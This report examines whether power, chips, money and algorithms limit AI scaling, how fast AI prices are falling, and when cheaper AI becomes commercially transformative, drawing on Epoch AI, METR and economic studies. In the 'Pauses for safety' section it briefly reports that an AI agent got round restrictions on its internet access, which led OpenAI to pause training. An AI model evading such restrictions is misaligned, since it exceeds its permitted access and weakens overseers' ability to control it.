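"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. By this measure, keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years. If that continues, the industry will need about four times as many researchers in twenty years to keep the same pace. Moore's law could end because further improvements no longer justify their cost, well before they become physically impossible.

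### What Epoch AI projected in 2024

The nearer limits are on how many chips companies can make, power and use. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated the largest training run each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
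| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays between successive steps | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. The projection extrapolated growth in training compute of about four times a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. From there, training compute would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029 at four times a year, but only in early 2032 at 2.5 times a year.

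The limit that data places on training compute depends on which kinds of data are counted. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, over 30 times as many as the largest known training set of 2024. Using all of it would allow models with about 30 times as many parameters, and so about 900 times as much training compute, or 8×10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that limit in 2028. Adding images and video could raise it roughly tenfold. Models can also write new training text, but Epoch AI left that out of its estimate because the evidence was mixed.

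The last row of the table reflects work that cannot happen in parallel. A model processes each batch of text layer by layer, and training has to finish one batch before starting the next. More chips cannot remove these delays, although larger batches and faster links can reduce them.

### Memory, packaging and factories

In 2024, the scarcest parts of the supply chain were memory and packaging. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which packaging plants join to the processor. Memory makers had sold almost all their output until 2026, and one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC planned to process about 34,000 wafers a month in its packaging plants by the end of 2024. It also planned to expand that capacity by 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 wafers a month. Ordinary wafers were less of a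 problem, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

From these figures, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year. If chips also become 1.41 times as fast each year, total computing power grows 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year. The actual rate since 2024, 2.5-fold a year, is near the top of that range. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, as many H100s as Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024. Supply constraints have so far slowed growth much less than the shortages of 2024 suggested they might.

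A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach 20 million in early 2029. Known plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the record would double about every 11 months and reach 20 million in early 2030. Developers can also connect several sites, so the 2024 projection for chips remains plausible.

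Building more factories would not remove another limit, memory bandwidth, which has grown about 23% a year per chip. If both trends continue, by 2030 bandwidth per chip would be about 2.3 times its 2026 level, while 16-bit speed would be almost seven times its 2026 level. For tasks limited by how fast data moves, an estimate of performance growth based on speed alone would be three times too high.

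### Electric power and construction times

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the cluster drew up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, those changes would divide the power requirement by 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

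Energy efficiency is improving about as fast as expected. Matching Colossus 2's computing power with H100s would take about 2.6 gigawatts, while the largest sites now draw just under one. Efficiency has therefore risen about 2.6-fold in the four years since the H100's release, close to the 2.7-fold gain that growth of 28% a year would give.

Six gigawatts is a small part of the roughly 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States, so the difficulty is getting enough power to the right place in time. Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, but transformers can take up to two years to arrive, new power stations have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten. Developers can avoid some of these delays by training across several regions. Sharing each update around a fibre loop 11,000 kilometres long would take only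 about 110 milliseconds, which would not limit a 300-day training run below about 6×10³¹ FLOP.

The cost of electricity is not yet a serious obstacle. Paying for new gas plants would have added about 20% to the cost of H100s, and Epoch AI expected this to reach 40% for the chips of 2030. The percentage rises because chips' speed per dollar improves faster than their speed per watt, so each dollar spent on chips requires more power.

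Construction times affect how soon a slowdown can begin. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites that open in late 2028 must be under construction by late 2026. A sudden fall or rise in investment would take up to two years to fully affect the supply of new sites.

### The useful length of a training run

Training runs cannot keep getting longer as they have since 2018, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date and the developer commits to its hardware and methods at the start. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts T years before the deadline achieves effective compute proportional to

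T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. With hardware price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is lower if algorithms improve faster. Epoch AI's best guess is that they improve tenfold a year when post-training is included, which lowers the limit to 4.6 months, a length the trend passed in about mid-2025. In practice, longer runs are less wasteful than the formula implies because developers can add new chips or change methods during a run.

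Once run length stops increasing, fivefold growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. They can do so for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But if their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% within about two years. Other users would compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than capacity.

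### Money

Spending will probably limit growth before physics does. From July to September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure around it, a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion. Its total for 2023 was $433 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. If Anthropic's kept quadrupling, its yearly rate would reach $640 billion in 2028 and $2.6 trillion in 2029. If it only tripled each year, it would still exceed $1 trillion in 2029.

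Companies can sustain such growth for a few more years only if revenue rises almost as fast or investors keep paying the difference. *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that investment in compute and research cannot grow at current rates much beyond 2030, so either AI soon becomes able to accelerate its own progress or progress slows. A forecast that includes this possible slowdown therefore places a larger share of the probability before 2030 than one that assumes constant growth. Transformative AI could still arrive later, since chips and algorithms would continue to improve.

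### Are hardware gains already exhausted?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that run models at low precision, thinks the limits are much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that computing is a physical process limited mainly by the need to move data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still have to travel across the chip and from memory. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip but could not supply them with data.

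He says GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since improved through one-time additions: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He thinks better ways of connecting chips in racks will add gains only until 2026 or 2027. Because each equal improvement in AI requires multiplying the compute used, and cheaper hardware no longer offsets this, he expected scaling to continue for one or two more years. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything people do, including physical work, will not happen.

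Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs), replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Existing models were also trained on older chips, so they do not yet show what the newest clusters can do.

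Dettmers is wrong about when price-performance stopped improving. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and its measure does not treat lower precision by itself as a gain. His view of the next few years is better supported. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit arithmetic makes training 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and triples peak inference speed. Lower precision, one of his one-off gains, was therefore still largely available to developers who train with 8-bit numbers, but few further reductions in precision remain.

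The unused capacity that Fu points to is also limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to an unattainable 100% would multiply useful training compute by five, equal to one year of growth at the recent rate. Adding the gain from 4-bit training brings the total to 9.5-fold, or about 17 months of growth. Much of the capacity also goes unused for the reason Dettmers gives. In figures that Ho and colleagues compiled, reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. Better software can reduce the number of reads but cannot eliminate them all.

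Neither argument settles whether human-level AI will arrive. By November 2026, newly sold computing power was still growing 2.5-fold a year and Epoch AI's capability index was still rising by 14 points a year. Dettmers's deadline for scaling has not fully passed, but nothing so far supports it. His conclusion also depends on claims that have little to do with chips, including the claims that robots will remain uneconomic for most physical work and that neural network designs are already close to the best possible.

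### A model of what a slowdown would delay

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how METR's time horizon would grow if growth in compute slowed. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

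Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithm quality, but 1−β replaces φ, and the only input to research is E, the compute used for experiments. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

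The second equation has no term for researchers, human or artificial. It assumes that research is limited by compute for experiments, which rules out a software-driven acceleration in which AI takes over research on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, and the model would no longer apply if such an acceleration began.

The result follows in three steps.

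1. The time horizon grows at the rate ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε is the percentage by which Y rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. While compute is growing quickly, A approaches that path within months.
3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, both grow at the same rate, and the growth of Y equals ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

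Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too, so F is a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Slower growth in compute reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

The paper also considers adding human researchers to the second equation. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation gives labour two thirds of the weight in research, whereas Ho and Whitfill's original estimate gave two thirds to compute. The choice makes little difference, since with compute growing four to five times a year, the first weighting gives a slowdown of about 43% and the second about 47%.

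### The check on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that share algorithms should lie on a straight line when log time horizon is plotted against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families whose models differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

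After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as its smaller ones instead of adding data in proportion. Correcting for this by using the Chinchilla formula to estimate the least compute that could have reached the same loss raised the share explained to 95%, with a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, ten times more training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same.

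This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude in compute, but the evidence comes from only two families. It does not test the second equation, because the algorithms within a family do not change. The claim that slower compute growth would slow the discovery of algorithms therefore depends on the assumption about research.

### Four years late, or seven

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its 2018 to 2025 pace.

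With this slowdown, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute kept growing at its old rate. AI that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by about seven years. That delay is longer because, at any given date, the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the growth to one month has to happen after the slowdown begins.

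As a simpler case, suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months from then on. A milestone one doubling away at that point arrives seven months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. Slower growth in compute would therefore only slightly delay abilities that AI is about to reach, but would greatly delay those that require much longer tasks.

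The forecast also depends on F remaining a power law. If the returns to compute diminish instead, as the flattening in the paper's data weakly suggests, the projected delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

### Faster progress since 2024

Later measurements do not fit the historical ratio. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Both recent doubling times are well below seven months.

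Over roughly the same period, annual growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, which is half the growth rate on a log scale. If time horizons had followed chip sales, their doubling time should have lengthened to more than a year.

This comparison does not test the model fairly, because the model uses a developer's own research compute. The largest developers used only part of the world's chips, and their spending continued to rise quickly. If OpenAI's compute spending triples each year and a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, its compute grows about 4.5-fold annually. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending gives about sixfold growth in compute. These figures are rough because they include inference, but they show no slowdown at the companies that train the leading models.

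Even so, compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. Given the slope of 0.45 and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as research compute. The table uses that ratio to show how fast research compute would have had to grow.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth of the horizon per year | Compute growth the model requires |
|---|---|---|
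| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | about 10-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | about 25-fold |

Something else must have contributed, most likely training for reasoning models, better data and more inference compute, none of which the model includes. The ratio between compute growth and horizon growth is not fixed, so a forecast based on the pre-2025 ratio can be badly wrong.

The new evidence does not show that a slowdown in compute would be harmless. The leading developers have not yet gone through one, so the model's central prediction remains untested. Methods such as reasoning may also have given a one-off boost, after which the older ratio could return.

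The 2033 date does look too late, however. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in about May 2027, and even at seven months, in spring 2028. Either date falls at or before the start of the slowdown in OpenAI's old projection, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. A later slowdown would then mainly delay longer tasks and higher reliability. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it may be hard to tell when AI passes the one-month mark.

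### Pauses for safety

Developers sometimes pause training for safety reasons even when they have the chips to continue. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause of a few weeks moves a forecast by a few weeks at most, because the chips can do other work in the meantime. Long or repeated pauses could delay transformative AI as much as a hardware shortage would, and forecasters could not predict them from trends in chips or spending.

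## When does cheaper computing make AI commercially transformative?

Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating, but computing is only part of the cost of an AI system. Better chips explain a quarter or less of the recent fall in the price of AI. Firms also adopt AI more slowly than its price falls. In July 2026 about a fifth of US firms used AI, and in a McKinsey survey published that August, most firms reported no effect on profit.

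### The break-even condition

A firm that wants to cut costs automates a task when the full cost of the AI system falls below the cost of the labour it replaces:

F/n + p + c < w

F is the cost of building the system and fitting it into the firm's work, and n is the number of times it performs the task before it needs replacing. Each time the task is performed, p is the price of the computing, c is the cost of having people check the result, and w is the cost of the labour.

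If AI costs four times as much as a worker and its total cost falls by a factor of g each year, the two will cost the same after ln 4 / ln g years. That is about 3.5 years if the cost falls only as fast as the speed per dollar of AI chips improves (a factor of 1.49 a year), about 10 months if it falls fivefold a year, and about 7 months if it falls tenfold.

In practice, the parts of the cost fall at different rates. Suppose the worker costs $10 per task and the AI costs $40, of which $34 pays for computing and $6 for integration and checking. If the $6 stays fixed, the computing cost must fall 8.5-fold, to $4, for the AI to match the worker. That takes 5.4 years, 16 months or 11 months at the same three rates. If integration and checking stay at $10 or more, the AI never becomes cheaper than the worker, even with free computing.

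Reliability matters too. If AI succeeds on a share s of the tasks, and a worker catches and redoes the rest, then AI pays (leaving out the fixed cost) when

p + c < s × w

If checking the AI's work on a $10 task costs $2, the firm can afford $3 of computing when the AI succeeds half the time and $7 when it succeeds nine times in ten. A better model can therefore break even without any fall in computing prices.

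The condition changes again when AI helps workers instead of replacing them. Eurasia Review's *Moore's Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer* cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI. If an agent costs $30 an hour, that extra output is worth up to $4.50 an hour. Experienced agents gained less, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The article argues that firms should measure the cost of solving a problem for good, because they pay again when a cheap answer fails and the customer comes back.

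### Which vision tasks were worth automating?

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an early model built on the break-even condition. Most earlier studies estimated which tasks AI might be able to do, but not whether anyone would pay for AI to do them. Svanberg and colleagues chose computer vision because its costs were easier to predict.

1. They searched the US government's database of occupations and found 420 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products or interpreting medical images.
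2. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, and how much it would cost to collect examples for training.
3. They estimated the five-year cost of adapting an existing vision model to reach that accuracy. Engineering came to about $1.8 million at the start and $243,000 a year for maintenance, with data and computing on top.
4. They compared this with what firms of each size pay people to do the task.

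The paper's example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A vision system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. By the paper's formula, renting a GPU for the hours spent checking costs at most $240 a year, a thousandth of the maintenance bill. At the paper's wage and benefit rates, a bakery would need about 150 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering costs alone.

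Firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay for vision work. Vision work is a small part of the economy, so these tasks make up 0.4% of all pay in US businesses.

Cutting the rental price of a GPU from 34 cents an hour to 10 cents changed this result relatively little. Cheaper engineering, cheaper data or a lower accuracy requirement had a larger effect, but no single change raised the share above 33%. Even with free computing, free data and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%, because so many vision tasks occupy only a few people at each firm.

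Svanberg and colleagues also simulated how the share of pay for vision tasks that is worth automating would grow if the cost of the whole system fell. If the cost falls 50% a year, the share reaches half by 2026, but some tasks still aren't worth automating in 2042. If it falls 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. When chips' speed per dollar rises 49% a year, the price of a given amount of computing falls 33% a year, which lies between these two cases. But the cost of the whole system would fall that fast only if engineers and data became cheaper at the same rate.

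Sharing a system has a larger effect. If one system did each task for the whole US economy, tasks accounting for 88% of vision pay would be worth automating at the costs of the time. According to the paper, suppliers are unlikely to reach that scale quickly, since they would have to win over many separate firms, some of which would not share their data. In a summary for Brookings, members of the team expected automation to come in two phases, with a first wave of tasks that are already worth automating and a slower second phase that depends on lower costs or new business models.

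The 23% estimate is uncertain. About 40% of the tasks need more than 95% accuracy, and the cost formula was not based on any data in that range. The estimate also assumes that each firm adapts a system to its own task. A general AI model that can do a task without being adapted spreads its development cost over many customers, so for those tasks 23% is probably too low.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that AI match a worker's accuracy. In its model, a firm can buy a less accurate system and leave the remaining work to people. This is often the cheapest choice because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. The paper estimates that about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating at the level of individual firms, mostly through partial automation. The two studies use different methods, so the difference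 between 23% and 11% does not mean that automation became less attractive. If partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, as Li and colleagues argue, many firms will keep paying for labour after computing has become almost free.

### How fast have prices fallen?

The price AI companies charge for performance at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. These prices come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score a model had to reach. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

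Falling prices per token can exaggerate the saving on a whole job, because reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software engineering. Its main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. Among the remaining models, the price of achieving a given score fell fivefold to tenfold a year.

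Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science benchmark came with higher spending per run. Costs therefore fell sharply for firms whose tasks an older model could already do, but rose for firms that always needed the best model.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two programmers to explain which buyers will find cheap models good enough and which will keep gaining from better ones. The first checks AI's work after every few hours' worth of coding, while the second wants AI to handle the longest task it can. The first needs only a low error rate on short tasks. That rate cannot go below zero, so cheap models eventually come close enough. The second always benefits from a better model, so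 the most expensive models can keep their lead. Much office work has a fixed pass mark, like the first programmer's, which favours cheap models.

The same distinction applies to a dispute between Epoch AI and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute. Ord argues that reasoning models impose a lasting cost on each use. Epoch AI replies that this cost is high only at first, because the price of any given capability drops quickly. The reply is convincing for tasks with a fixed pass mark, but less so for a buyer who keeps moving on to harder tasks.

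A later Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Like Gundlach's team, they count the tokens used as well as the price per token. In one example from the report, cited in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of answering a science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they fall 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, which compounds to about 75-fold and less than fivefold a year. Companies may be able to charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch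 up, though the report does not test this explanation.

### What an ordinary buyer pays

These estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so they describe a buyer who keeps switching. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked instead how prices moved across all the text and code models on sale. He combined benchmark results into one capability score per model and fitted

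log price = α + β × capability + month effect

The change in the month effect is the change in price at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Handling errors in the capability scores differently, or leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training, gives central estimates between 29% and 59%. All of the decline came in 2025.

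The price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Buyers got better value because new models launched at prices close to those of the older models they outperformed. A firm that stays with one model, perhaps because it has tested its whole process on that model, misses almost all of this gain.

Zhu's estimate is far below 13-fold a year, and the difference between average and cheapest models explains only part of the gap. In his data, even the lowest listed price per token for models above a fixed capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year. The studies cover different periods and thresholds, and nobody has fully reconciled their results.

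None of this settles what happened to the price of a completed task. Zhu estimated it in an August 2026 version of his paper but withdrew the result in the November revision. He had calculated the price from each model's token prices and the number of tokens it used, but the token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he applied to all earlier months. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in that price. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

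The table applies each rate to an AI system that costs four times as much as a worker, assuming that its whole cost falls at that rate.

| What the measure follows | Yearly fall in price | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price of the same model (Zhu) | 7% | 20 years |
| Price of a given chip speed (Epoch AI) | 33% | 3.5 years |
| All models, at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% (29% to 59%) | 2.7 years (1.6 to 4.1) |
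| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 80% to 90% | 7 to 10 months |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score (Emberson and Roodman) | 92% | 6 to 7 months |

### How much of the fall comes from chips?

If speed per dollar grows 49% a year, better chips account, on a log scale, for 25% of a fivefold yearly fall in price and 17% of a tenfold yearly fall. The rest comes from software and competition between suppliers.

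Gundlach's team estimated how much algorithms contributed to falling AI prices by looking at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The team divided the fall in these prices by the improvement in hardware, which left about a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, including better data and distillation. Prices of closed models fell somewhat faster, which the team attributes to growing competition. The method assumes that sellers of open models did not change their profit margins much.

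Prices can also fall suddenly without any new chip. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% (Willison, 2026). The company credited software improvements, some of which another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found by looking for work that left GPUs idle. Chips improving at 49% a year would take four years to deliver the same fivefold saving. Hardware still contributed indirectly, because OpenAI needed a great deal of compute to train a model that could find such improvements.

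### Why falling prices do not fix an adoption date

Rapidly falling prices can delay adoption. Tom's Hardware asks why a firm should commit to a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. Suppose a system costs $1 million to install and saves $300,000 a year for five years, so it would pay for itself. If the installation price halves every year, waiting one year cuts that price by $500,000 and gives up only $300,000 in savings, so the firm should wait. If the price falls by 20% a year, waiting cuts it by only $200,000, so the firm should buy now. Falling token prices alone give less reason to wait, because a firm that has installed its system can usually benefit from them too.

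Surveys show AI adoption rising steadily, but much more slowly than prices have fallen. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If the lowest price for a given benchmark score kept falling fivefold to tenfold a year, it fell about threefold to fivefold in those eight months. The 2026 AI Index puts adoption at 88% of surveyed organisations in 2025, according to Eurasia Review, but it surveys a different group and counts any organisation that uses AI in at least one part of its business. Neither figure measures how much work AI does.

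Profits are a stricter test of AI's commercial impact than use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Integration and training costs may be holding profits back for now. Competition could also force firms to pass the savings on to customers, in which case AI could raise productivity without raising profits.

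### Computers and the productivity statistics

Earlier computers also spread for a long time before economists could see their effect. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which is now known as the productivity paradox. US output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then nearly 3% a year until about 2004, when growth slowed again. Many economists gave computers much of the credit for the faster growth.

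Pplware reports that in Emberson and Roodman's comparison series, the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. At that average rate, a dollar bought almost 9,000 times as much computing in 1995 as in 1973. Anyone dating the productivity boom from that price alone could have placed it almost anywhere in those 22 years.

One explanation for the delay between cheaper computing and its economic gains is that firms had to reorganise first. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first used a large motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned factories around them. AI may spread faster, since firms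 can buy it over existing networks, but they still have to change how they work.

Measurement is another explanation. The US government adjusts software prices by following the same products over time, according to Zhu, and this method misses most of the gain from new AI models. Official figures could therefore understate the growth of AI services, though the effect on total productivity would be small while people spend little on them.

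The share of work that AI affects also limits the gain. As a rough rule, productivity rises by the share of total costs that AI affects times the proportional saving on those costs. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 20% of all pay, and pay is 60% of total costs. The gain is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%, which adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it takes ten years. In the late 1990s, annual productivity growth rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Matching that increase for a decade would require the same saving on tasks that make up half of all pay. This rule leaves out new products and faster research, which could raise growth by much more.

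### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to tell from economic data whether computing is about to make the whole economy grow much faster. His central question is how easily people and firms substitute information, such as computing and software, for everything else.

On the demand side, overall growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. If information gets cheaper and buyers respond by spending a larger share of their money on it, the fast-growing sector counts for more and overall growth speeds up. If they spend a smaller share, the slow sectors count for more and overall growth is held back, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. The table shows a simple case in which information starts at 2% of spending and becomes ten times cheaper relative to everything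 else. Its output grows 30% a year, while output in the rest of the economy grows 1%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share afterwards | Growth of the economy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.1% | 2.8% |

The same fall in the price of computing can thus slow economic growth or speed it up. Economists can tell which is happening from computing's share of spending, but not from its price.

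On the supply side, Nordhaus considered an economy in which capital, increasingly in the form of computers and software, can replace labour. As such an economy approached rapid growth, productivity growth would accelerate, and both capital's share of income and information equipment's share of all capital would rise. Most of his tests failed on US data. The two shares were rising, but too slowly to transform the economy within a few decades, and he concluded that such an acceleration was not near.

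His data predate the AI boom, but chip sales allow a partial update of the test based on information's share of capital. In 2025 buyers spent more on AI chips even though each dollar bought much more performance, as the case for acceleration requires. By the end of the year, spending had reached an annual rate of $240 billion, or about 0.2% of world output. If it kept growing at its 2025 rate of 63% a year while world output grew 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would reach 5% of output in about seven years.

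However, chip sales are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Companies buy chips because they expect future customers, so an investment boom can raise information's share of capital for several years before output per hour rises, or even if it never rises. Nordhaus's productivity test is therefore harder to pass, and it comes closest to measuring whether AI has become commercially transformative.

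## How has hardware growth shaped what businesses expect?

For decades, chip makers, their suppliers and software firms invested on the assumption that transistor counts would keep doubling on schedule, which helped make it true. AI companies now present their own growth as a new Moore's law, but the analogy is weak because Moore's law gave buyers more computing for the same money, while most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from spending more. Whether that spending pays off depends on future revenue and on how long the chips keep their value.

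### A timetable for the chip industry

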